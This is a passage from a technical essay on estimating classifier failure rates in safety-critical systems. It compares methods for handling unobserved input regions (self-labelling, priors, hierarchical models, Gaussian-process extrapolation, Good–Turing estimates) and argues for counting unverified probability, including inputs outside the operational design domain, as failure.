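| Dense synthetic data | 0.0079 | 0.0052 | 1.5 |

If the test data follow the operational profile, both columns estimate the same quantity and should roughly agree. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low cell failure rates on the Siemens data to a robust classifier. Self-labelling is a more likely reason for the gap, since sparse data leave more cells unobserved and more errors undetected. The weighting cannot explain the gap on the sparse data, because the profile there is almost flat and the unweighted average is also about 0.008. Separate averages for observed and unobserved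 cells would show whether self-labelling is the cause.

Zhao and colleagues concede that their assumption is strong if there are "failure regions" where the classifier does worse than random guessing. They suggest finding a way to detect such regions and paying people to label them. Dong and colleagues keep the assumption and repeat the advice.

Human labelling is efficient here because one label serves a whole cell. Choosing which cells to label is difficult because most unobserved cells will never receive an input. An assessor can avoid this choice by labelling inputs that have already arrived. In the earlier example with 5,000 fresh inputs, 60 fell outside the observed cells. If people label those 60 and find that the classifier got them all right, the failure rate in the previously unobserved cells is below about 0.05 with 95% confidence. If it got three wrong, the estimate is 0.05 and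 the upper bound is about 0.12.

### Leaving the cells out

The estimator that Dong and colleagues use for images implicitly gives all other inputs the average failure rate of the tested regions. The proof is short. Let W be the total probability of the tested regions and λ̄ their weighted average failure rate. If all other inputs fail at rate r, then

λ = Wλ̄ + (1 − W)r

and setting r = λ̄ gives λ = Wλ̄ + (1 − W)λ̄ = λ̄.

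If W is below 1, no other value of r gives this result. In the running example, leaving out the unobserved cells is therefore the same as setting λ_u to 0.002.

Zhao and colleagues explicitly offer the same choice. They suggest evaluating the most probable cells until these cover, say, 99% of the probability, then giving the rest either a worst-case failure rate or an average based on the tested cells. Dong and colleagues' variance formula for the later estimator covers only the uncertainty from sampling the tested regions, so the confidence bound narrows as they test more regions, even though the missing mass stays the same.

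The average failure rate of the observed cells is a fair guess for the others if data are missing for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as a camera sometimes failing to save images. But cells are usually unobserved because inputs in them are rare, and a classifier has had little or no training on rare inputs. On the Siemens data, the classifier's error was 0.0005 on its training data and 0.018 on test data, 36 times as high. If the observed cells are the ones that contain training data, their failure rate could be a poor guide to the others.

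The results for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, also suggest that rare cells are harder. Zhao and colleagues evaluated the 170,000 most probable cells in a compressed version of the image space. The average failure rate was 0.037 when weighted by cell probability and 0.107 when unweighted. The unweighted average can be higher only if less probable cells tend to have higher failure rates, and the cells they left out are even less probable. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the two averages were almost equal, at 0.234 and 0.238. On the Siemens data, the weighted average was higher. An assessor therefore has to check how the failure rate varies with cell probability in each new problem.

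The estimator also gives common inputs too much weight. It uses one region for each collected data point, so common inputs already have more regions than rare ones. Weighting each region by its probability counts how common an input is a second time.

For example, suppose common scenes make up 90% of inputs and fail at a rate of 0.01, while rare scenes make up 10% and fail at a rate of 0.11. The true pmi is 0.020. If each region around a common scene has nine times the weight of a region around a rare one, the estimator gives

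(0.9 × 9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 × 0.11) / (0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.011

An unweighted average over randomly drawn regions would give 0.020 if the data follow the operational profile, as the paper assumes. The weights would make sense if the data covered the input space evenly, regardless of use.

### Starting from a prior

A Bayesian assessor describes each cell's failure rate with a probability distribution, the prior, and updates it as test results come in. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1. With a Beta(α, β) prior, f failures in n tests give a mean failure rate of

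(α + f)/(α + β + n)

The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), so a cell without any tests gets 1/2.

That is a reasonable way to express ignorance about a single region. With many cells, however, the result depends heavily on the grid. Suppose a classifier passes 10,000 tests without a failure, and the assessor gives every cell its own uniform prior:

| Number of cells | Tests per cell | Mean failure rate |
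|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.0098 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.33 |

Bringing every cell of the Siemens grid down to 10⁻³ would take 998 failure-free tests per cell, or about 62 million in total.

Separate priors can also produce unjustified confidence. If there are 10,000 equally probable unobserved cells with independent uniform priors, λ_u has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of only 0.003, so an assessor who knows nothing about any of these cells would be almost sure that their average failure rate lies between 0.49 and 0.51. The cells should not be treated as independent, because a classifier that does badly in one unfamiliar cell is likely to do badly in others too.

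Other priors give different estimates. Beta(1, 999) has a mean of 0.001, so an assessor who chose it would meet the target in a cell with no test data.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a way to avoid committing to one prior. The assessor specifies the prior only in part, for example as 90% confidence that the classifier's accuracy is above 0.999, and then considers every prior that fits. A sceptical assessor can use the most pessimistic result.

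For unobserved cells there are no test results to update the prior. If the assessor is 90% confident that λ_u is below 0.001, the highest possible mean is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101

Nearly all of this comes from the remaining 10% of doubt. To lower the figure to 0.002, the assessor would need to be 99.9% confident, and that confidence would have to come from something other than tests in those cells.

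### Borrowing from other regions

If the cells are not independent, results from tested regions can inform the estimate for untested ones. HIP-LLM, the method in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, does this for language models. It divides tasks into domains, such as coding, and each domain into subdomains, such as basic Python and data science. The success rate θ in each subdomain has the prior

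θ ~ Beta(μν, (1 − μ)ν)

where μ is the average success rate in the domain and ν says how closely the subdomains cluster around it. All subdomains in a domain share the same μ and ν.

For given μ and ν, a subdomain with C successes in N tests has a mean success rate of (C + μν)/(N + ν). With no tests this is μ, so an untested subdomain gets the average the model has learned from the others. As tests accumulate, the mean moves toward the subdomain's own observed success rate. With μ = 0.9 and ν = 20, ten successes in ten tests give 0.933, and a thousand in a thousand give 0.998.

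μ and ν need priors as well. HIP-LLM uses a Beta(a, b) distribution for μ and a Gamma distribution with parameters c and d for ν. The assessor gives a range for each of the four parameters instead of a single value. The method then calculates the results for many combinations and reports the lowest and highest, which together form an envelope. The experiments let a and b vary from 1 to 12, and c and d from 1 to 25. Before any tests, these ranges allow a mean failure rate anywhere from 0.08 to 0.92.

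Assessors should check the extreme combinations of a and b. In the paper's example, someone who expects a success rate between 0.8 and 0.9 picks a range of 8 to 18 for a and 2 to 4 for b. But a = 8 and b = 4 give a mean success rate of 0.67, so the highest expected failure rate for an untested subdomain is 0.33 instead of the intended 0.2.

Tunctürk and colleagues applied the method to language models that read saved pages from the European Chemicals Agency and list the hazard statements for a substance. They ran three models ten times on each of nine substances, two with a single hazard statement and seven with several. Three runs were lost to technical errors.

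| Model | Failures, several statements | Failures, single statement | Envelope for the failure rate, single statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0 of 20 | 0.001 to 0.076 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 69 | 0 of 18 | 0.002 to 0.115 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 0 of 20 | 0.002 to 0.137 |

None of the models failed on a substance with a single statement, but the upper end of a model's envelope is higher the more often it failed on the other substances. With independent uniform priors, all three models would have had a mean failure rate of about 0.05. GPT-5-mini did not fail in any of its 90 runs, so its upper end of 0.076 must come from the pessimistic priors in the set.

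It makes sense to trust 20 clean runs less when the same model often fails on similar tasks. The exact figures deserve less trust because ten runs on one substance are not independent, and the single-statement group contains only two substances. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of runs, the overall envelope for GPT-5-mini went from 0.0005–0.036 to 0.004–0.34.

The envelope also leaves out sampling error, because it shows only how the mean changes with the prior. In a simulation in the HIP-LLM paper, the envelope of medians ran from 0.574 to 0.582 and missed the true reliability of 0.586, even though the model had the correct operational profile.

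Uncertainty about the profile widens the envelope further. Tunctürk and colleagues also assessed a system in which the three models vote. The envelope for its failure rate was 0.0264 wide when single-statement substances made up 20% of the inputs, and 0.0382 wide when that share could be anywhere from 5% to 35%.

The system's failure rate was between 0.0010 and 0.0336 for single-statement substances, and between 0.0443 and 0.0691 for the others. The lowest overall failure rate is 0.35 × 0.0010 + 0.65 × 0.0443 = 0.0291, and the highest is 0.05 × 0.0336 + 0.95 × 0.0691 = 0.0673. Uncertainty about the missing mass has the same kind of effect in a cell-based model.

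Borrowing from tested regions can give a misleading failure rate when the untested region is unlike them. HIP-LLM places the two sets of reading questions on which GPT-4o scored 90.9% and 55.2% in the same domain. If nobody had tested the harder set, a model based on closely clustered subdomains would have estimated a failure rate near 9% for it, when the true figure was about 45%. Each domain in those experiments has only two subdomains, too few to show how much subdomains vary, so the estimate depends heavily on the prior for ν.

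A cell-based model has many more regions to learn from. Suppose the running example has 1,000 evaluated cells, and the classifier fails throughout two of them and nowhere in the rest. If ν is close to zero, each cell counts as roughly one trial, and the mean failure rate for an unobserved cell is

(b + 2)/(a + b + 1,000)

With a and b between 1 and 12, this ranges from 0.003 to 0.014. The prior still makes a large difference because failures are so rare.

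This is an average over cells rather than over inputs, so a rarely visited cell counts as much as a frequently visited one. That helps if rarely visited cells fail more often. But the model still treats unobserved cells as a random sample from the same population as the evaluated ones, even though they are unobserved because inputs seldom reach them.

### Extrapolating from neighbouring cells

An assessor can also give more weight to the evaluated cells that most resemble the unobserved one. In *Active Assessment of Prediction Services as Accuracy Surface Over Attribute Combinations*, Piratla, Chakrabarty and Sarawagi (2021) estimate a classifier's accuracy for each combination of attributes such as indoor/outdoor and day/night. They expect many combinations to have "very few, if any" examples.

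They use a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar combinations have similar accuracy. The similarity of two combinations a and a′ is

K(a, a′) = s · exp(−D²/l)

where D is their distance on a map that the model learns from the data, and s and l set the strength and reach of the smoothing. At D² = l, the similarity is 37% of its maximum, and at D² = 4l it is about 2%.

For combinations with few observations, they also average the results of the nearest neighbours, weighted by similarity. If an unobserved cell has neighbours with failure rates of 0, 0.001 and 0.005 and similarities of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the weighted average is 0.003/2 = 0.0015. Far from any data, the Gaussian process predicts its starting value, an accuracy of 1/2, so an isolated cell gets the same failure rate as under a uniform prior.

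Piratla and colleagues found that a standard Gaussian process estimates uncertainty poorly because it does not account for how many observations each combination has. Adding a separate parameter for the spread did not solve this, because the parameter came out about the same for combinations whose numbers of observations differed by orders of magnitude. They then added a term that links the spread to the number of observations. On four real classifiers, the full method reduced squared error by an average of 80% compared with existing methods. That average does not show how well the method performs on combinations with no data.

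Smoothness is a fair assumption when cells differ in a physical condition that affects the classifier gradually, such as distance, rain or fading daylight. For example, the failure rate of an unobserved cell for moderate rain can reasonably be estimated from evaluated cells for light and heavy rain. The assumption is poor for sudden changes, such as a new design of traffic light or the sun shining straight into the lens. It is also doubtful when closeness is measured by differences in pixel values, because tiny changes to an image can change a classifier's output.

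Extrapolation can find errors that self-labelling misses. In the example with the misplaced border, the classifier is wrong everywhere between 0.50 and 0.55. If a few cells in that strip contain labelled data, they have a failure rate of 1, which raises the estimates for the unobserved cells around them.

An assessor can test the assumption by hiding a block of evaluated cells, predicting their failure rates from the rest, and comparing the predictions with the observed rates. Hiding single cells would make the test too easy, because each hidden cell would still be surrounded by evaluated ones.

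In the running example, an unobserved cell among typical evaluated neighbours gets a failure rate of about 0.002, and an isolated one gets 0.5. If isolated cells hold a tenth of the missing mass, λ_u is 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.052. The result depends almost entirely on how many cells count as isolated, which depends on how far the smoothing reaches.

### Using the cells hit once

Cells hit exactly once resemble unobserved cells in how rarely inputs reach them. The reasoning behind the Good–Turing estimate also works for failures. After n + 1 inputs, the expected number of misclassified inputs that are alone in their cell is (n + 1) Σ p_j λ_j (1 − p_j)ⁿ. Dividing this by n + 1 gives the expected probability, after n inputs, that the next one falls in an unobserved cell and the classifier gets it wrong. With m₁ for the number of misclassified inputs among the f₁ cells hit once,

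uλ_u ≈ m₁/n, and therefore λ_u ≈ m₁/f₁

If the classifier misclassifies 6 of the 120 inputs in the running example, λ_u is about 0.05, or 25 times the rate in the evaluated cells. This estimate requires no assumption about smoothness or the classifier's accuracy, but the inputs must be independent, correctly labelled and not used by the developers for training, because a classifier may have memorised its training data. Six failures give only a rough estimate, compatible with a true rate of 0.02 or 0.11.

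Assessors who have labels for rare inputs should prefer this estimate or the one from labelled fresh inputs, because the alternatives depend on assumptions about how the classifier behaves where nobody has checked it.

| Method | λ_u in the running example | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Self-labelling | Close to 0, never above 0.5 | The classifier's most common answer is right in every cell |
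| Leaving the cells out | 0.002 | Unobserved cells fail as often as evaluated ones |
| Uniform prior for each cell | 0.5 | Results from other cells are irrelevant |
| Partial prior, 90% confidence in a rate below 0.001 | Up to 0.101 | The confidence is justified without tests |
| Hierarchical prior, 2 of 1,000 cells failing, ν near zero | 0.003 to 0.014 | Unobserved cells belong to the same family as evaluated ones |
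| Neighbouring cells, a tenth of the missing mass isolated | 0.052 | Failure rates change smoothly |
| Labelled fresh inputs, none of 60 wrong | Below 0.049 with 95% confidence | Fresh inputs are independent and follow the operational profile |
| Cells hit once, 6 of 120 inputs wrong | 0.05 | Inputs are independent and played no part in training |

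## Counting unverified probability as failure

All the methods in that table rely either on an assumption about untested inputs or on labels that an assessor may not have. The alternative is to count every unverified input as a failure. This worst-case default sets the failure rate to 1 in unobserved cells, in untested cells and outside the ODD. The resulting figure is often uncomfortably high, but it requires no assumption about how the classifier behaves on unverified inputs.

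### The bound

Let V be the unverified mass. Every input falls either in an evaluated cell or in V, and no failure rate can exceed 1, so

λ ≤ Σ Op_i λ_i + V

where the sum covers the evaluated cells only.

In the running example, V is q + (1 − q)u = 0.003 + 0.997 × 0.012, or about 0.0150. The other 98.5% of inputs fall in evaluated cells, where the classifier fails at a rate of 0.002, which adds 0.0020. The pmi is therefore at most 0.0169, about 17 times the target. If the classifier got every unverified input right instead, the pmi would be 0.0020. These two limits differ by V, however good the classifier is.

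The results from the evaluated cells cannot justify a limit below 0.0169, because a classifier that fails on every unverified input would produce the same results in those cells as one that fails on none.

The bound must hold if the values on its right-hand side are the true ones. In practice they are estimates, so the assessor should replace them with upper bounds. The 5,000 fresh inputs gave a 95% upper bound of 0.015 on the missing mass, which raises the overall bound from 0.0169 to about 0.020. This calculation still treats λ_s and q as known. If the assessor instead uses separate upper bounds for u, λ_s and q, each with at most a one in sixty chance of being wrong, all three hold together with at least 95% confidence.

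The guarantee bounds the failure probability averaged over all use. If one snowy town supplies 1% of the inputs and all of them are unverified, the classifier could get every input from that town wrong without exceeding the bound.

### Verified intervals on a line

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) uses the same rule without dividing the input space into a grid. Its illustration has one input variable, so all inputs lie on a line. For each data point, a verifier proves that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere within a distance d of that point. If inputs are spread evenly along the line, the classifier's error is at most ε, the share of the line outside these intervals.

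The text calls ε "a lower bound" on the error, but ε is an upper bound, as the inequality printed beside it correctly shows.

Suppose ten such intervals, each 0.08 long, lie on a line of length 1 without overlapping. They cover 0.8 of it, so ε is 0.2. Zhao and colleagues do not treat this as certain, because the verification tool may have a fault, and a point inside an interval may have a different correct label from the data point at its centre. They therefore hold the bound with a confidence θ, which the assessor has to judge:

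Pr(error ≤ ε) = θ

The definition also fails to require that the classifier's answer be correct, only that it stay the same within an interval. If the classifier mislabels one of the ten data points, the proof can still succeed, and the classifier may then be wrong throughout the interval around that point. The error could be as high as 0.28. Only intervals around correctly classified points should count as covered.

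The example also depends on the input having only one dimension. In eight dimensions, 10,000 cubes with a side of 0.08 cover at most 0.002% of the unit cube, so the bound for evenly spread inputs would be 0.99998. Real inputs are concentrated in a small part of the space, and Zhao and colleagues assume an even spread only for illustration. But an assessor who drops that assumption has to estimate how much probability the verified regions hold, which involves all the difficulties of estimating missing mass.

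### Evaluating the most probable cells first

The default is also one of the two options that *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* offers an assessor who can afford to test only the most probable cells. The other is to give the remaining cells an average rate. The three-cell example from the start, with 70%, 20% and 10% of the inputs and failure rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.2, shows how differently they behave:

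| Cells evaluated | λ with the rest at 1 | λ with the rest at the average of the tested cells |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable cell | 0.3007 | 0.0010 |
| Two most probable cells | 0.1027 | 0.0030 |
| All three | 0.0227 | 0.0227 |

Under the default, which counts unverified probability as failure, evaluating a cell lowers the estimated failure rate by Op_i(1 − λ_i), so further testing can never raise it. With the average over evaluated cells, the estimate rises from 0.001 to 0.0227 as testing proceeds. An assessor who stopped after one cell would have reported a rate too low by a factor of about 23, and a developer who suspected high failure rates in the rare cells would have had a reason to stop testing early.

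If the assessor stops at 99% of the probability, as the paper suggests, the default adds 0.01 to λ, ten times the running example's target of 10⁻³. To meet that target, the evaluated cells would have to cover more than 99.9% of the probability, and the classifier would have to almost never fail in them.

The paper does not state which option its image results used. Its figure of 0.037 for the handwritten digits can include the default only if the tested cells hold at least 96.3% of the probability, because otherwise the remainder alone would exceed 0.037. If they held 97%, the failure rate in the tested cells would be 0.037 with the average or 0.007 with the default. Anyone who publishes such a result should give the coverage and the failure rate assumed outside the tested cells.

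Both versions of the model apply the default to cross-boundary cells, which contain data points with different labels. This is cautious, since a classifier that gives one answer throughout such a cell is right about one of the labels. It can also increase λ substantially. If inputs were spread evenly over the Siemens square and the data showed a vertical border between red and green in all 250 cells it crosses, those cells would add 0.004 to λ. Halving the side of every cell would reduce this to 0.002 but leave more cells unobserved.

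### Partly verified cells

A formal proof often covers only part of a cell. Suppose it establishes that the classifier is right in a share c of the cell, and that the classifier fails at an unknown rate r in the rest. If inputs are spread evenly within the cell,

λ_i = (1 − c)r ≤ 1 − c

The worst-case rate is therefore one minus the proportion proved robust. Dong and colleagues set the rate to the proportion itself, and the 2021 paper has the same wording. They describe this as conservative, so they presumably meant the proportion not proved robust.

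Mistaking the verified fraction of a cell for its failure rate is dangerous when the proof covers little of the cell. A cell with a proof for 10% of its area gets a failure rate of 0.1 instead of 0.9, and a cell where the verifier proved nothing gets 0 instead of 1.

Even the corrected rule is of little use for images. If the proved region is a smaller box with 90% of the cell's width in every direction, it covers 81% of a two-dimensional cell and 43% of an eight-dimensional one. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so the box would cover only 0.9⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻³⁶, of the cell, and the worst-case rate would be practically 1.

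Sampling the unverified part of a cell can recover some of the proof's value. If the proof covers 90% of the cell, and the classifier is wrong on 2% of random points drawn from the rest, the cell's failure rate is about 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. The assessor then has to allow for sampling error only in the remaining tenth of the cell.

### Verification by branch and bound

Branch and bound replaces the fixed grid with boxes that the verifier splits as needed. For each box, the verifier calculates limits on the classifier's output, which may show that the classifier is always right or always wrong within the box. If they show neither, the box is unresolved, and the verifier splits it in two and repeats the calculation for each half.

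The procedure can stop at any time and still give valid limits on the failure probability. The lower limit is the total probability of the boxes where the classifier is wrong throughout, so it treats unresolved boxes as safe. The upper limit adds the probability of the unresolved boxes, treating them as violations, just as the worst-case default treats unverified cells as failures.

For example, take inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correct label changes from red to green at 0.50, but the classifier changes its answer at 0.55, so its true failure probability is 0.05. If the verifier always halves the unresolved box, the limits develop as follows:

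| Splits | Lower limit | Upper limit | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0313 | 0.0625 | 0.0313 |
| 7 | 0.0469 | 0.0547 | 0.0078 |

Each split halves the gap, so ten splits would bring it below 0.001. A fixed grid would need about a thousand cells for the same precision.

The gain shrinks quickly in higher dimensions, because the unresolved boxes lie along the classifier's border, and the border gets larger. A border that stretches across an eight-dimensional cube passes through at least 10²¹ boxes with a side of 0.001. Choosing split points well can reduce the number, but only if the border is simple.

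The example also assumes that the verifier's limits are exact. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes solvers that return yes or no from faster methods, such as interval arithmetic, that only approximate the limits. An approximate method may fail to prove that a safe box is safe, so more boxes stay unresolved. The paper estimates that these faster methods can handle networks with up to about 10,000 hidden neurons, whereas leading networks already had millions.

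Most importantly, verification requires the correct label for every input. In the example, a rule gave the label (red below 0.50, green above). Nobody has such a rule for camera images, so a verifier can work only in small regions around labelled images. However long it runs, the probability of inputs outside those regions still counts towards the upper limit.

### Combining guarantees from many boxes

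Bensalem and colleagues propose a monitor that runs alongside a neural network and compares each new input with recorded ones. It groups similar recorded inputs and encloses each group in a box. The monitor accepts the network's decision if the new input falls in a box where the network did well, and rejects it if the network did badly there.

They want two statistical guarantees for this system, one that limits the network's error inside each box and another about the probability that a future input falls in a known box. They leave combining the two to future work.

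If the error is at most ε in every accepted box, at most a share η of inputs falls outside these boxes, and every input outside them counts as a failure, then the failure probability satisfies λ ≤ ε + η. Bensalem and colleagues remark that a monitor strict enough to reject everything would make the network safe but useless. Such a monitor would have η = 1 here, so the bound would guarantee nothing.

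Proving a limit for each box separately takes far more tests than necessary, because λ depends only on the average error over the accepted boxes. To show with 95% confidence that the error in a single box is below 0.001, testers need 2,995 tests without a failure. If there are 1,000 boxes and all the limits must hold together with 95% confidence, each box needs about 9,900 failure-free tests, or nearly ten million in total. If testers instead fix the boxes beforehand and draw one sample from all of them, in proportion to use, they can bound the average error at 0.001 with 2,995 failure-free tests in total.

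### Doubt about the argument itself

An assessor may also doubt the whole argument, for instance because the verification software has a bug or the data come from the wrong streets. The worst-case default has a counterpart for this. Suppose the assessor is confident to degree 1 − x that the failure probability is at most y. If the argument is sound, the next input fails with probability y at worst. If it is unsound, the failure probability could be as high as 1. The overall probability of failure on the next input is then at most

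(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

With y = 0.0169 from the running example and a doubt of 1%, this is about 0.027. With a doubt of 5%, it is about 0.066, most of which comes from the doubt. To claim 10⁻³ on this basis, the assessor would have to be at least 99.9% sure of the argument, even if the argument showed that the classifier was perfect. Few assessors could be that sure of a verification tool and a set of labels.

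The result differs in meaning from λ because the unverified mass is a share of inputs, whereas x is a degree of belief. If the argument is sound, the classifier will be wrong on at most 1.69% of inputs in the long run, however much the assessor doubts the argument. The figure of 0.027 is how likely the assessor should consider an error on the next input, not a forecast of 27 errors in every thousand.

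This kind of doubt can also shrink as the system is used, and conservative Bayesian inference is based on that idea. Zhao and colleagues credit the technique to a 2011 paper by Bishop, Bloomfield and others. It updates every prior that fits the assessor's partial beliefs with the test results, then reports the least favourable answer. If the assessor is 90% confident that λ is at most 0.0001, the highest mean failure probability before any tests is about 0.1. After 10,000 independent inputs from the operational profile without a failure, the highest mean falls to about 0.000104. The tests have made very high failure rates almost impossible, so the remaining doubt no longer needs to count as certain failure.

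In the 2020 framework, the verified intervals supply only the initial belief, and failure-free operation is supposed to supply the remaining confidence. This works only if the initial bound is at least as strict as the final claim. If an assessor believes only that λ is probably below 0.0169, some priors that fit this belief give no probability to values below the target of 0.001. Under the least favourable prior, no number of successful tests can create confidence in that target. An ordinary statistical test does better here because it needs no prior belief, and 2,995 labelled inputs without a failure support the target with 95% confidence.

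*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* extends the technique to incomplete failure records. Its example is a monitor that either allows an autonomous vehicle's next move or intervenes. The monitor can intervene needlessly (a false positive) or fail to intervene when it should (a false negative), but the log may record only that it was wrong. The assessor starts with 90% confidence in a very strict accuracy target and needs 95% confidence in the safety claim.

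The missing detail makes no difference until a failure occurs. After a single failure, an assessor who does not know its type can get back to 95% with enough further successes, but one who knows that it was a false positive may never do so. If that assessor has set a minimum only for the total failure rate, the permitted priors include one under which a good monitor never intervenes needlessly. Under that prior, a single needless intervention proves that the monitor is not good.

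So the assessor with the poorer records reaches the more optimistic conclusion, although both use the least favourable prior. Recovery is impossible only because the assessor allows a rather extreme prior. If both assessors also believe that each type of failure has some minimum probability, however tiny, either can return to 95% with enough further successes. But after the same number of successes, the one who does not know the type of failure is still more confident. A worst-case calculation therefore may not stay cautious after part of the data has been discarded.

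### Is the bound too loose to be useful?

The most common complaint about the worst-case default is that the assessor learns little about the classifier from it. In the running example, 88% of the bound comes from the unverified mass. Cutting the failure rate in the evaluated cells from 0.002 to 0.0002 lowers the bound only from 0.0169 to 0.0152. Retraining the classifier on snowy scenes might prevent many accidents, but the bound would not change until somebody had checked the classifier's answers on such scenes.

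This is a good reason not to use the bound to compare classifiers. If two classifiers have the same unverified mass, the assessor can directly compare their results in the evaluated cells. But for a safety claim, I think it is right to refuse credit for unchecked improvements. Developers who believe their classifier handles rare scenes well can label some to check. Suppose they label the 60 fresh inputs that fell in unobserved cells and find no errors. Then none of the 5,000 fresh inputs was both in an unobserved cell and misclassified, so with 95% confidence these cells add at most about 0.0006 to λ, instead of 0.015.

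A stronger complaint is that a worst-case figure for the machine may be compared with an average figure for people. Dong and colleagues see average human performance as a promising basis for setting targets for many systems, but a machine that is actually safer than people may fail such a comparison. Human drivers face unfamiliar situations too, and nobody assumes that they crash in all of them.

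But nobody needs to assume anything about the drivers, because accident statistics already include what happened to them in unfamiliar situations. The fair comparison is between those statistics and the machine's own record over a similar amount of use. Until such a record exists, an assessor can report both limits, 0.0020 and 0.0169 in the running example, and say that the evidence does not show where the true value lies between them. Two limits are less satisfying than a single number, but a regulator can use them to see whether the problem is a bad classifier or a lack of data.

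Counting unverified probability as failure is especially useful for systems with a backup. Zhao and colleagues note that the two channels of such a system do not fail independently, since a difficult input is likely to make both fail. Suppose two traffic-light classifiers each have a bound of 0.0169, and an accident requires both to be wrong. Multiplying the bounds gives about 0.0003, well below the target. But if the developers trained and tested both classifiers on the same 10,000 inputs, both have the same unobserved cells and could fail there together, so the worst-case bound for the pair is still 0.0169.

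### When the bound is too low

Setting a failure rate to 1 protects the assessor only against errors in that rate. The bound can still be too low for other reasons.

The unverified mass may be larger than the estimate. The operational profile can change after the assessment, for example when winter comes or the manufacturer starts selling in another country. A mistake in the calculation can also make the estimate too low. Kernel density estimation may place some probability outside the input space. Suppose the weights of all cells add up to 0.71, and those of the evaluated cells to 0.70. Adding up the weights of the remaining cells gives an unverified mass of 0.01, while subtracting the evaluated cells' weights from 1 gives 0.30, which is much safer. If the assessor is sure that the missing 0.29 is an artefact, they can first divide all weights by 0.71, which gives an unverified mass of about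 0.014.

Wrong labels in the evaluated cells are harder to notice, because a classifier trained on the same mistakes will reproduce them. Whenever the classifier is wrong, either its output differs from the recorded label or the recorded label is wrong. The error rate in the evaluated cells is therefore at most the measured rate plus the share of inputs with wrong labels. If 1% of the inputs there have wrong labels, the error rate could be as high as 0.012 instead of 0.002, and the bound for the running example rises to about 0.027. An assessor can estimate the share by having people relabel a random sample, though they will sometimes disagree because the image is ambiguous.

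The bound also counts every misclassification equally, although in the Siemens problem only calling a red light green is dangerous. A worst-case bound on dangerous failures has to assume that every failure on unverified inputs is of this kind, because nobody knows what mixture of errors the classifier makes there. If a tenth of the errors in the evaluated cells are dangerous, the worst-case rate is 0.0002 from those cells plus the full 0.0150 from unverified inputs, or 0.0152. Applying the one-tenth proportion to the whole bound would give 0.0017, about a ninth of that rate.

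## Inputs from outside the operational design domain

The worst-case default counts inputs from outside the ODD as failures, as it does inputs in unobserved cells. In the running example, out-of-domain inputs add 0.003 to the bound of 0.0169. That alone is three times the target of 10⁻³, and testing inside the ODD will not reduce it.

An input from outside the ODD may have no correct label, whereas an unobserved cell has one that has not yet been determined. A classifier whose only labels are "red light" and "green light" must still output one of them when a power cut has switched the lights off, and its requirements may not specify which is correct. ISO (2022) calls this kind of gap an "insufficiency of specification" in ISO 21448, its standard for road-vehicle hazards that arise without any fault in the electronics. One of the standard's examples is a system that cannot handle an uncommon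 road sign because the sign is missing from the specification.

Developers collect training data for the conditions they have specified. Estimating a failure rate from neighbouring cells may be reasonable for an unobserved cell within those conditions, but it has little justification for conditions the data were never meant to cover.

How often such inputs occur depends on who uses the system and where. Suppose the traffic-light classifier's ODD is Germany, all cars drive equally far, and 2% of them belong to commuters who do 15% of their driving in France. Then q is 0.02 × 0.15 = 0.003. If the share of commuters doubles, so does q, even if the classifier stays the same. This q is an average over all drivers, and the value is 0.15 for the commuters and zero for everyone else.

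A manufacturer can make q zero by defining the ODD as unlimited, as it is at Level 5, the highest of the six levels of driving automation used in ISO 21448. The classifier would be no better at recognising French traffic lights, whose probability would move from q to the missing mass.

### Claims about the ODD and claims about all use

Under the worst-case default, an assessor can claim that the classifier in the running example fails on at most 1.40% of inputs inside the ODD. Across all inputs in use, including those from outside the ODD, the assessor can claim that it fails on at most 1.69%.

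Confusing them matters more as the classifier improves. Suppose the developers evaluate every in-domain cell and reduce the in-domain failure rate to 0.0005, half the target. If they report this as the product's failure rate, the product appears to meet the target. But the rate over all use could be as high as 0.003 + 0.997 × 0.0005 = 0.0035, three and a half times the target. Even a classifier that never failed inside the ODD would miss the target if it got more than a third of out-of-domain inputs wrong.

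A conditional claim is enough if something else keeps the system inside its ODD, such as a fence around a mine where driverless trucks work. Otherwise, the assessor should report q and the evidence for it next to the conditional figure.

The boundary of the ODD also has to be clear before an accident happens. Otherwise a manufacturer can declare the conditions of each accident out of scope, and no accident will ever count against the conditional claim. For automated valet parking, *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) gives each condition a unit and limits. For example, rain is heavy from 0.77 centimetres an hour, and the severity of fog depends on visibility in metres.

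They also let a decision tree refine the limits from simulated drives, which can produce strange boundaries. One of their published rules, for driving faster than about 57 km/h in heavy rain, places visibility of up to 2.6 km inside the ODD and clearer air outside it. Somebody should check such rules before using them to calculate q.

### The out-of-scope probability

Kläs and colleagues give out-of-domain use its own term in the safety argument. With λ_in for the failure rate inside the ODD, their formula in the notation used so far is

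λ ≤ (1 − q)λ_in + q

In one example, a safety-related failure means that the classifier misses a stop sign and gives no warning that it may be wrong. The example assigns a failure rate of 1 to inputs outside the operational design domain because there are infinitely many of them and nobody can test a representative sample.

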